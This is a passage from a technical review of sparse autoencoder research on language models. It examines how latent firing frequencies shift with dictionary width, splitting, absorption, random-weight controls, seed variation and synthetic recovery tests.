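The mean frequency is L0 divided by the width. Llama Scope has 50 active latents per token at widths of both 32,768 and 131,072, so the mean must fall from 50/32,768 (0.0015) to 50/131,072 (0.0004). This fourfold drop shifts the mean left by 0.6 orders of magnitude on a logarithmic axis. The Llama Scope paper says the shift was expected for this reason.

An L1 penalty does not fix L0, but in practice L0 changes much less than the width does. The table shows this for five of the eight L1 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small with the same penalty. The mean frequency is calculated from the other columns.

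| Width | L0 | Mean frequency | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 1.14 |

The width grows 128-fold and L0 by only a quarter, so the mean falls about 100-fold.

This arithmetic determines the mean frequency but not the shape of the histogram. In Llama Scope, every latent in the wider dictionary could fire a quarter as often as a matching latent in the narrower one, which would shift the whole histogram left by 0.6 orders of magnitude. Or 32,768 of the latents could account for 45 of the 50 firings per token, and the other 98,304 for the remaining five. The first group would then have a mean of 0.0014, almost as high as before, and the second a mean of 0.00005. The histogram would have a hump close to the old one and a taller one to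 its left.

Useless latents make it harder to compare frequencies across dictionary widths. Wider dictionaries often have a larger share of dead latents, and in 2023 they also had many latents in the ultralow-density cluster.

### Discovery, splitting and absorption

The extra latents in a wider dictionary can change the frequencies in at least three ways. They can represent rare features that the narrower dictionary left out, split a broad latent into several narrow ones, or fire on specific cases in place of a general latent, which is called absorption. The table gives an invented example, starting from a narrow dictionary with one latent that fires on 1% of tokens.

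| Change | Latents in the wider dictionary | Firings per 1,000 tokens | Mean frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | one at 1% | 10 | 1% |
| Discovery of an unrelated feature | one at 1%, one at 0.1% | 11 | 0.55% |
| Splitting into ten equal parts | ten at 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Absorption by a specific latent | one at 0.9%, one at 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% |

Discovery, splitting and absorption all lower the mean frequency, and discovery and absorption lower it by almost the same amount. Discovery does not change the original latent's frequency, splitting removes that latent, and absorption takes away some of its firings. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare individual latents between dictionaries.

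Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 has three: one fires mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Together, the three latents seem to cover the same tokens as the single one, so each fires less often mainly because they divide one concept between them.

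These divisions can still reflect structure in the model. The letter and digit latents predict different next tokens because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one token of digits is unlikely to follow another. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has clusters of very similar features, and that a narrow dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. On that view, splitting reveals finer features that were already in the model, and it differs from discovery only in degree.

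When Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematics and physics through the same three widths, some latents split and others merged into new combinations. The frequencies of the new latents therefore need not add up to the frequency of an old one.

### How absorption lowers a general latent's frequency

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated absorption with artificial data. They created four features with perpendicular directions and trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million examples. Feature 0 was present in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

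In the next setup, feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 was also present, though each occurred as often as before. Latent 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, so its frequency fell from 25% to 20%. Latent 1 still fired in 5% of examples, but its decoder column now combined the directions of both features.

Training favours this solution because it lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose both features are present with strength 1 and all decoder columns have length one. Two separate latents would each fire with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation by firing with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in a similar setting. The reduction depends on the hierarchy, because if feature 1 often occurred without feature 0,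 the combined latent would wrongly add feature 0's direction.

They tested for absorption in a language model using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to read the new word's first letter from the model's activations. Then they searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose encoder row best matched the probe for each letter.

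No SAE had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. A latent's firing frequency is p = qR/P, where q is the letter's frequency in the text, R is the latent's recall and P is its precision. A first-letter latent would therefore fire less often than its letter occurs when L0 is low, and more often when L0 is high.

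In an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fires there instead. Its decoder column is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the S latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

Removing the "short" latent's contribution reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent's. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carries the first-letter information on that token, and that the feature is not necessarily absent just because the S latent does not fire there.

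### How common is absorption?

Before counting absorption, Chanin and colleagues had to rule out ordinary splitting. In one SAE, for example, the letter L has separate latents for upper and lower case, and neither would be expected to cover the other's tokens. The absorption rate in *A is for Absorption* takes this into account:

1. Train a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If another latent raises the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.
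2. Find tokens on which the probe gives the right letter but all the latents in the split are silent.
3. On those tokens, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter depends on each latent.
4. Count an absorption if the most important latent is well ahead of the next and points at least slightly in the probe's direction.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

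The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. Absorption also occurred in L1 SAEs on two other small models and in TopK SAEs on one of them, so it is not limited to JumpReLU SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly. The count also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

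Even so, absorption is unlikely to explain much of the leftward shift. A general latent that loses 10% of its firings moves left by less than 0.05 orders of magnitude, and one that loses half moves by 0.3, whereas quadrupling the width in Llama Scope moves the mean by 0.6. Absorption matters more when reading the frequency of a particular latent, because the missing firings look arbitrary unless one knows which latents absorbed them.

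*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) traces both splitting and absorption to inconsistency. Ordinary training reconstructs each sample separately, so nothing makes the autoencoder use the same latent for the same feature every time. The paper proposes a penalty that encourages consistency across samples. Comparing frequency histograms with and without such a penalty, at the same width and L0, would give a rough estimate of how much of the shift in frequencies comes from splitting and absorption.

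### Moving latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

A more direct way to tell whether a wide dictionary's latents carry new information is to add them to a narrow one. The reconstruction should improve if a latent supplies something the narrow SAE is missing, and get worse if the narrow SAE already represents the same thing, because it is then counted twice.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, tried this with the GPT-2 SAEs in the first table and two on Pythia. They added all 1,536 latents from one SAE, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. They also measured the cosine similarity between each added latent's decoder column and the closest one in the narrower SAE. They classed latents with a similarity of 0.7 or less as novel and the others as reconstruction latents.

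| Kind of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

43% of the wider SAE's latents are novel, judged by their similarity to the narrower SAE's latents. Bussmann and Leask put the share at about 35% across their SAEs. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower SAE has a similarity of only 0.35. On tokens where this latent fires, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher, so the narrower SAE failed to capture something on those tokens.

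Classifying latents by their effect on reconstruction error gives different results from classifying them by similarity. Of the 1,536 latents, 909 (59%) improved the reconstruction, including almost a third of the reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary, but changing it would not resolve the mismatch, because one latent can both repeat information from a narrower SAE and add new information. For example, they found that a weekday latent in their narrowest SAE corresponds to latents for individual days in the SAE with 49,152 latents. A Monday latent repeats that the word is a weekday and adds which day it is.

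Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The full wider SAE has 18% lower error than the narrower one, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. They also raised L0, as expected for latents that capture new information. Bussmann and Leask then replaced groups of latents in the narrower SAE with the matching reconstruction latents from the wider one. Most individual swaps raised the error slightly but lowered L0, so the reconstruction latents mainly represent information the narrower SAE already captured, with fewer firings.

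When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match with similarity above 0.7. The 6% without one is far below the 43% in the comparison of different widths, so differences between training runs seem to explain only a small part of the apparent novelty. They also repeated the stitching with two Gemma Scope SAEs, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and again found both kinds of latent, although the similarity at which latents stopped helping was 0.4 instead of 0.7.

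The stitched dictionaries also show how much lower frequencies are when narrower latents replace broad ones. Bussmann and Leask built one with 10,485 latents by starting from the narrowest SAE and adding only latents unlike any already included. They retrained its decoder but left the encoder unchanged, so each latent fired on the same tokens as before. Its L0 was 109.7, which gives a mean frequency of 1.0%, about three times the mean in the ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents. The stitched dictionary keeps many broad latents that the ordinary SAE replaces with narrower ones.

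Neither paper reports the frequencies of novel and reconstruction latents separately. Plotting the two groups in one histogram would show whether the rarest latents in a wide dictionary are mostly novel or mostly reconstruction latents.

### Rare latents built from common parts

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in wider SAEs resemble several latents in narrower ones. To study this, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of their SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE describes each column using about four of its 2,304 latents. For the Albert Einstein column, these include latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

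Such a combination, like the "blue square" latent, is rarer than any of its parts. If three independent features each occurred on 1% of tokens, a latent for all three would fire on one token in a million. A wide dictionary can therefore gain very rare latents even if every underlying feature is fairly common. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so the known parts leave much of each latent unexplained.

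It is hard to tell from a single example whether a wider SAE has learned a new feature. He et al. found a latent for Brexit in a Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 latents, while the closest latent in the narrower SAE responds to historical movements in general. They take this as evidence that wider SAEs learn entirely new features. But the Brexit latent could also be a finer division of the general latent, or a combination of features for Britain, the European Union and referendums. Adding it to the narrower SAE would show whether it contributes new information, but He et al. compared only the directions and descriptions of 36 latents on one theme.

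### A theory of how latents are shared out

Michaud and colleagues adapted Ari Brill's model of neural network scaling to SAEs. Their theory shows how an SAE should divide its latents among features if adding latents always improves its description of a common feature, such as one whose values lie on a circle.

As before, the feature at rank i has a frequency pᵢ proportional to i⁻ˢ, and nᵢ latents reduce the loss on it to nᵢ⁻ᵇ. (Michaud and colleagues write b as β, and s as 1 + α.) They also assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The SAE then has to choose the numbers nᵢ to minimise

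Σᵢ pᵢ nᵢ⁻ᵇ, with Σᵢ nᵢ = m

where m is the width. One more latent for feature i lowers the loss by about b pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+b). In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) ∝ i⁻ᵍ, where g = s/(1+b)

Let J be the number of features the SAE finds. The rarest of them gets one latent, so nᵢ = (J/i)ᵍ, and adding up all the latents gives

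m = Jᵍ (1 + 2⁻ᵍ + 3⁻ᵍ + … + J⁻ᵍ)

What happens next depends on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing.

- If g is below 1, which means b is above s − 1, the sum grows roughly as J^(1−g)/(1−g). Then m ≈ J/(1−g), and the number of features found is J ≈ (1−g)m. Doubling the width doubles the number of features.
- If g is above 1, which means b is below s − 1, the sum approaches a constant Z. Then m ≈ ZJᵍ, and J ≈ (m/Z)^((1+b)/s). The number of features grows more slowly than the width, so the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks towards zero.

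With s = 1.5, the formulas give roughly the following numbers.

| b | g | Features found with 1 million latents | Features found with 10 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 260,000 | 2.6 million |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 26,000 | 170,000 |

In the first row, the SAE uses about four latents per feature at both widths. In the second row, it uses about 38 at the smaller width and 57 at the larger one. Most of the extra latents represent features that the smaller SAE had already learned.

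### An illustration: what this would do to the histogram

To turn the allocation into frequencies, assume that exactly one of a feature's latents fires whenever the feature is present, and that its latents share the work equally. This is a simplification for illustration, not a measurement. Each latent then has the frequency

pᵢ/nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(b/(1+b))

With b = 0.25, the number of latents for a feature grows as the feature's frequency to the power 0.8, while the frequency of each latent grows only as the feature's frequency to the power 0.2. A feature on 10% of tokens is 1,000 times as frequent as one on 0.01%, so it gets about 250 times as many latents. If the rare feature has one latent, which fires on 0.01% of tokens, the common feature has about 250 latents that each fire on 0.04%, only about four times as often. The histogram therefore has no latents near 10%.

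Making the dictionary wider would move all these latents further left, though neither feature had become rarer.

With s = 1.5, b = 0.25 and a million latents, the theory predicts that half of the latents would represent the ten most common features, and that the highest latent frequency would be only about 20 times the lowest. Measured frequencies within one SAE often span several powers of ten, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must be wrong for real SAEs. Features may differ in how many latents they can use, or latents may divide a feature unequally. An SAE could still use many latents for a few common features.

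### Do real features take up many latents?

The theory's practical importance depends on b, which nobody has measured for the features of a language model. Michaud and colleagues instead trained L1 SAEs on artificial shapes. For the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with b around 0.05. At that value, the slower growth in the number of features occurs whenever s is above 1.05.

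When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as a feature can vary in strength, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, or 14 for a seven-dimensional feature. The SAE had probably learned two latents for each axis, one for each direction, much like the antipodal pairs among dense latents. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the worrying scenario. It would also keep latent frequencies much closer to feature frequencies, because a latent that covers one direction of an axis can fire on up to about half of the tokens where the feature is present, however wide the dictionary is.

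Their estimates of s are less convincing. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency and measured the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000. It was −0.74 for the SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with about 32,000. They read these slopes as values of α between 0.5 and 0.7, but they define the slope as −(1 + α), so s would be 0.57 to 0.74. An s below 1 would rule out the slower growth for any positive b. The slopes describe latents, though, so they may be weak evidence about features.

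The difference between the two slopes could be an effect of dictionary width. Rank 10,000 is 61% of the way through the narrower dictionary but only 31% of the way through the wider one. If the frequencies are log-normal, the curve gets steeper towards the rare end, so the same range of ranks has a gentler slope in the wider dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues make a second estimate, which they call highly speculative, from the rates at which language models improve with size. If each feature corresponds to one of the skills a model learns, published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would imply an s of 1.07 to 1.34. With s in this range, features shaped like spheres of fixed radius would cause the slower growth, but features that vary in strength would not.

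Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of crowding. If many latents covered one small shape, each should have a neighbour with nearly the same decoder column. Few latents had such a neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose closest neighbour had a similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired over more than 250 million tokens. In an SAE on Inception-v1, an image model, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, but these might only be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

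This is reasonable evidence against thousands of latents covering a circle or another shape with few dimensions. It is weaker evidence against shapes with more dimensions, where latents can be farther apart. If 1,000 latents were spread at random over a sphere in seven dimensions, the typical similarity between nearest neighbours would be about 0.9, so a search for values above 0.97 would miss most of these pairs.

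## What changes when the network is randomised or the dictionary is retrained?

The shape of a firing-frequency histogram could come from the language model, the text, or the way SAEs train. Researchers use two controls to separate these causes. One replaces the language model's weights with random numbers, which removes everything the model learned, but keeps the text and the SAE training recipe the same. The other keeps the language model and retrains the SAE from a different random seed.

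### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step-0:** the weights the model had before its training began.
- **Re-randomised including embeddings:** Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
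- **Re-randomised excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token) and its output matrix.
- **Fresh-noise control:** the trained weights, but with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs.

The word "papers" always enters the network as the same vector in the first four versions, but as a different vector each time in the fresh-noise control, so the control's activations carry no information about the text.

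All the main SAEs used TopK with k = 32 and had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Training used 100 million tokens, and repeating it with a billion tokens on two of the models gave similar results.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE by how well a language model's explanations predicted which tokens activate them. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the fresh-noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for the trained and random versions, and often much worse for the control.

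In the Step-0 version of the largest model, one latent fires on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such latents make the high scores less surprising, because a latent for a single word is easy to explain and even an untrained network passes on which word it was given. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average interpretability scores cannot show whether SAEs learn more from trained models than from untrained ones.

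### Token entropy

A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did separate the trained models from the random ones. Let π(v) be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v, counted over the texts where the latent fires most strongly. The latent's token entropy is

H = −Σᵥ π(v) ln π(v)

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3.

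Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. In the fresh-noise control, it was high at every layer because no token had a consistent vector for a latent to detect.

High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, since the control's uninterpretable latents also have high entropy. Entropy and interpretability are more informative together. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens were generally harder to explain, whereas the trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

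Token entropy is hard to convert into a firing frequency, because Heap and colleagues compute it only from the strongest activations. A latent could fire strongly on "papers" and weakly on hundreds of other tokens. Its entropy would be near zero, but it would fire far more often than "papers" occurs.

### What would a random network's histogram look like?

No one appears to have published firing-frequency histograms that compare trained and random versions of a language model. Such a comparison would be the most direct way to see how much of the histograms' shape depends on what the model learned.

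Heap and colleagues fixed both k and the width, so the mean frequency is the same in all five versions, at about 0.00012 for the largest Pythia model. Only the spread around that mean could change.

There is a good reason to expect a heavy tail from a random network too. Consider an extreme case in which context has no effect, so that each token in the vocabulary always produces the same activation and always activates the same 32 latents. The frequency of latent i is then

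pᵢ = Σᵥ qᵥ

where qᵥ is the frequency of token v in the text and the sum covers the tokens that activate latent i. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an average latent would respond to 32 × 50,000/262,144, or about six of them. For a latent that fires often, one common token would usually supply most of the sum, and the latent would inherit that token's frequency.

If token frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the token at rank r makes up 1/(11.4r) of the text, and the most common token makes up 8.8%. The table assumes that common tokens share few latents. It compares the result with the earlier worked example, which also had k = 32 and used the power law that Ayonrinde fitted to SAEs on a trained model.

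| Firing frequency | Tokens in this range | Latents in a context-free network | Latents under the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 8 | 260 | 340 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 79 | 2,500 | 3,400 |

A network that encodes only the current token could therefore produce nearly the same number of frequent latents, with the same tenfold growth from one range to the next. So a power law in an SAE's histogram is weak evidence that the model has learned features with power-law frequencies.

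Word frequencies still cannot explain the densest latents, because no latent in the context-free network fires on more than 10% of tokens unless several common tokens share it. Real random networks might have dense latents for other reasons, for example if all their activations share a large common component.

The fresh-noise control would help interpret the comparison, because its latents' firing rates cannot reflect word frequencies. If its histogram were as broad as the others, SAE training would be the likely cause. If its histogram were narrow but those of the random networks were broad, the breadth would probably come from the text. Differences between the trained model and all the random versions would be the best evidence of something the model learned.

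### One-layer models and board games

Bricken and colleagues found a clearer difference in one-layer models, where interpretability scores effectively separated random models from trained ones, as Heap and colleagues point out. This fits the gap Heap and colleagues found in the smallest Pythia models, but it does not explain why the gap narrows in larger ones.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The rules determine what is on the board after each move, so researchers can check whether an SAE has found known properties such as "there is a knight on F3". According to Heap and colleagues, the SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

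The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A latent can get a high interpretability score by tracking any property that a person can describe, including the presence of one word. The chess test requires a particular property, such as whether a knight is still on F3, which depends on all the moves since it arrived there. A network that mostly passes on the current token has little information about those earlier moves.

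Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure of text tends to match its meaning. A concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in language, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be. Latents in random networks may therefore look meaningful mainly where words already divide the data in a meaningful way.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's random starting weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both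 pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this test, only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent is to recur in another run. They compared only decoder columns, again with a threshold of 0.7. The table shows how their results depend on the sparsity rule, for SAEs with 16,384 latents and similar L0.

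| Sparsity rule | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

L1 SAEs have the most reproducible latents and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 and Gated SAEs than with TopK. They suggest that overlap falls with width, but Gerasimov and colleagues found less consistent results in GPT-2 and Pythia. Quadrupling the width raised the share of latents that almost never recur from 6% to 47% at one Pythia layer, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at one GPT-2 layer.

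More training makes latents more reproducible, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and found that only 2% of the latents in one trained on 5 million tokens had close matches in one trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%, although reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%.

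They also combined the two controls by training SAEs from different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents did not recur across seeds at a wide range of similarity thresholds, even though some latents had high interpretability scores. Stability between seeds therefore distinguished a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores might not have done.

Even if a random network's latents simply detect words, they could differ between seeds because each latent would have to cover many tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents with k = 64. In a context-free network, the average latent would therefore have to respond to about 200 different tokens, and each seed could group them differently. The SAEs of Heap and colleagues were wide enough for much more specific latents, which might recur more often.

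### Do frequent latents recur more often?

The evidence on how firing frequency relates to recurrence is mixed. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents that recurred in nearly every run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never recurred. The latter make up about a tenth of the TopK dictionary but account for only about 3 of its 64 firings per token.

Paulo and Belrose counted how often latents fired over 10 million tokens. The most frequent latents in their first SAE recurred in all eight other SAEs, and the least frequent recurred in none. Between these extremes, however, many latents with no counterpart in the other SAEs fired more often than latents that recurred in all of them, and better-matched latents tended to fire less often.

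Averaging could explain part of the disagreement. If about 110 of the recurring GPT-2 latents each fired on 20% of tokens, they alone would account for the gap between 0.44% and 0.18%, even if the typical recurring latent fired no more often than the others. Such dense latents are probably not the whole explanation, since Gerasimov and colleagues also show that the non-recurring latents are concentrated at lower frequencies. The studies also used different parts of different models, the residual stream in GPT-2 and an MLP output in Pythia.

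Within each study, the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so the starting weights alone determined which of several possible latents each SAE learned. If a rare latent appeared in one SAE but not another, this was not because the second SAE was trained on fewer examples of it.

Rarity also cannot fully explain why the non-recurring latents matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off a random group of recurring latents with switching off a group of non-recurring ones four times as large. The larger size more than made up for the non-recurring latents' lower average frequency, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Explanations of the non-recurring latents more often mentioned parts of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while explanations of the recurring ones more often mentioned phrases.

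### Can the histogram be stable when the latents are not?

A histogram shows how many latents fire at each frequency, but not which ones, so two SAEs can have the same histogram without sharing any latents.

Suppose a language model represents ten independent, normally distributed variables with equal spread in a ten-dimensional subspace. Any ten perpendicular axes in that subspace describe the variables equally well. If an SAE has a latent for each end of each axis, with a firing threshold of half a standard deviation, every latent fires on 31% of tokens, whichever axes the SAE uses. Two SAEs with randomly chosen axes would therefore have identical frequency histograms for these latents. But a typical latent's best match in the other SAE would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6, which is below the usual cutoff for a match.

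Researchers have found that dense latents span similar subspaces in different runs, as do latents that rarely recur. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. When they placed 20 features in a shared plane, SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the plane but not the individual features.

Large numbers of latents also make histograms stable. Suppose each SAE's latents are a random sample from a much larger set of equally useful candidates. The count in a bar expected to hold 1,000 latents would typically vary by about 32, or 3%, from seed to seed, so the bar would look nearly the same in every run even if the runs had few latents in common.

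None of these seed studies appears to compare whole histograms between runs. One older hint comes from Nanda's two L1 SAEs, which both formed a cluster of ultra-rare latents with nearly the same encoder direction.

If the histograms turn out to be stable across seeds, that would rule out the SAE's starting weights as the source of their shape. The shape could still come from the text, width or sparsity rule rather than from the language model, because SAEs with different seeds share all three.

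### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the SAEs' weights fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probing score measures how well a single latent identifies a known concept, and the editing score measures how well a change to the latents alters one fact without altering others.

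| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder columns kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The small gaps in probing support this, but the claim that the partly random SAEs "match" trained ones is too strong. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents tested had interpretability scores above 0.7.

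The SAE in the second row is also much less random than it sounds. A decoder column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction that it learned. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.6 is far higher than chance would produce. The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was also free to change during training.

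The same arithmetic suggests that some disagreement between seeds comes from the starting weights. Suppose two SAEs each have a latent for the same feature, and both decoder columns have a cosine of 0.8 to their own random start and 0.6 to the feature. The cosine between the two columns is then about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so they would not count as a match. Korznikov and colleagues found that many decoder columns in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine of about 0.8 to their starting directions after 10% of training, when reconstruction was already good. Longer training should reduce this effect, which fits the finding that overlap between seeds grows with training.

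Few latents were dead, even in the partly random SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found that the share of latents with a frequency below one in a million was 0.1% in the fully trained SAE, 0.5% with a random decoder and 1% with a random encoder. A low share of dead latents is therefore not evidence that the latents point in learned directions. A full histogram for the random encoder would be more informative, because training can change how often its latents fire only by adjusting their thresholds and offsets. If that histogram resembled one from a fully trained SAE, the usual shape would not depend on the encoder having learned which directions to detect.

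## Can a sparse autoencoder recover frequencies that are known in advance?

Nobody knows which features a language model has or how often it uses them, so there is no true frequency to compare a latent's frequency with. Artificial activations avoid this problem, because the researcher chooses the features. A full test would have four steps:

1. Give each feature i a direction vᵢ and a frequency qᵢ.
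2. For each sample, draw at random which features are present and how strong they are, and add them up: x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢvᵢ, where cᵢ is the strength and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.
3. Train an SAE on the samples alone.
4. Match latents to features by direction, and plot each latent's frequency pᵢ against the true qᵢ.

Researchers have often carried out the first three steps, but apparently nobody has published the plot in the fourth. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) planned something similar. They generated features that occur in 2% or 20% of samples and listed the correlation between learned and true frequencies as a measure to report later. Their new type of SAE trained poorly on this data, so they gave no result. The published evidence is indirect, showing which features SAEs find and how accurately the latents fire.

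### Which features does an SAE find?

Korznikov and colleagues, who also tested partly random SAEs, ran an experiment that shows how recovery varies with frequency. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the same L0 as the data. In one version, every feature occurred in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0003% to 6.3%.

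| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries and is trained on the sum of their losses, so the first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. When the features had unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance and found almost only the most frequent features.

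If each SAE had found features in order of frequency, a recovery rate of 8% would cover those with frequencies above 2.9%, which account for 55% of all firings in the data. TopK's 43% would cover those above 0.09%, which account for almost 99%. The features that TopK missed therefore matter little for reconstruction. They matter more for a histogram, where every latent counts equally. Up to 57% of the TopK latents match no feature, so more than half of the histogram could show frequencies that don't correspond to any feature in the data.

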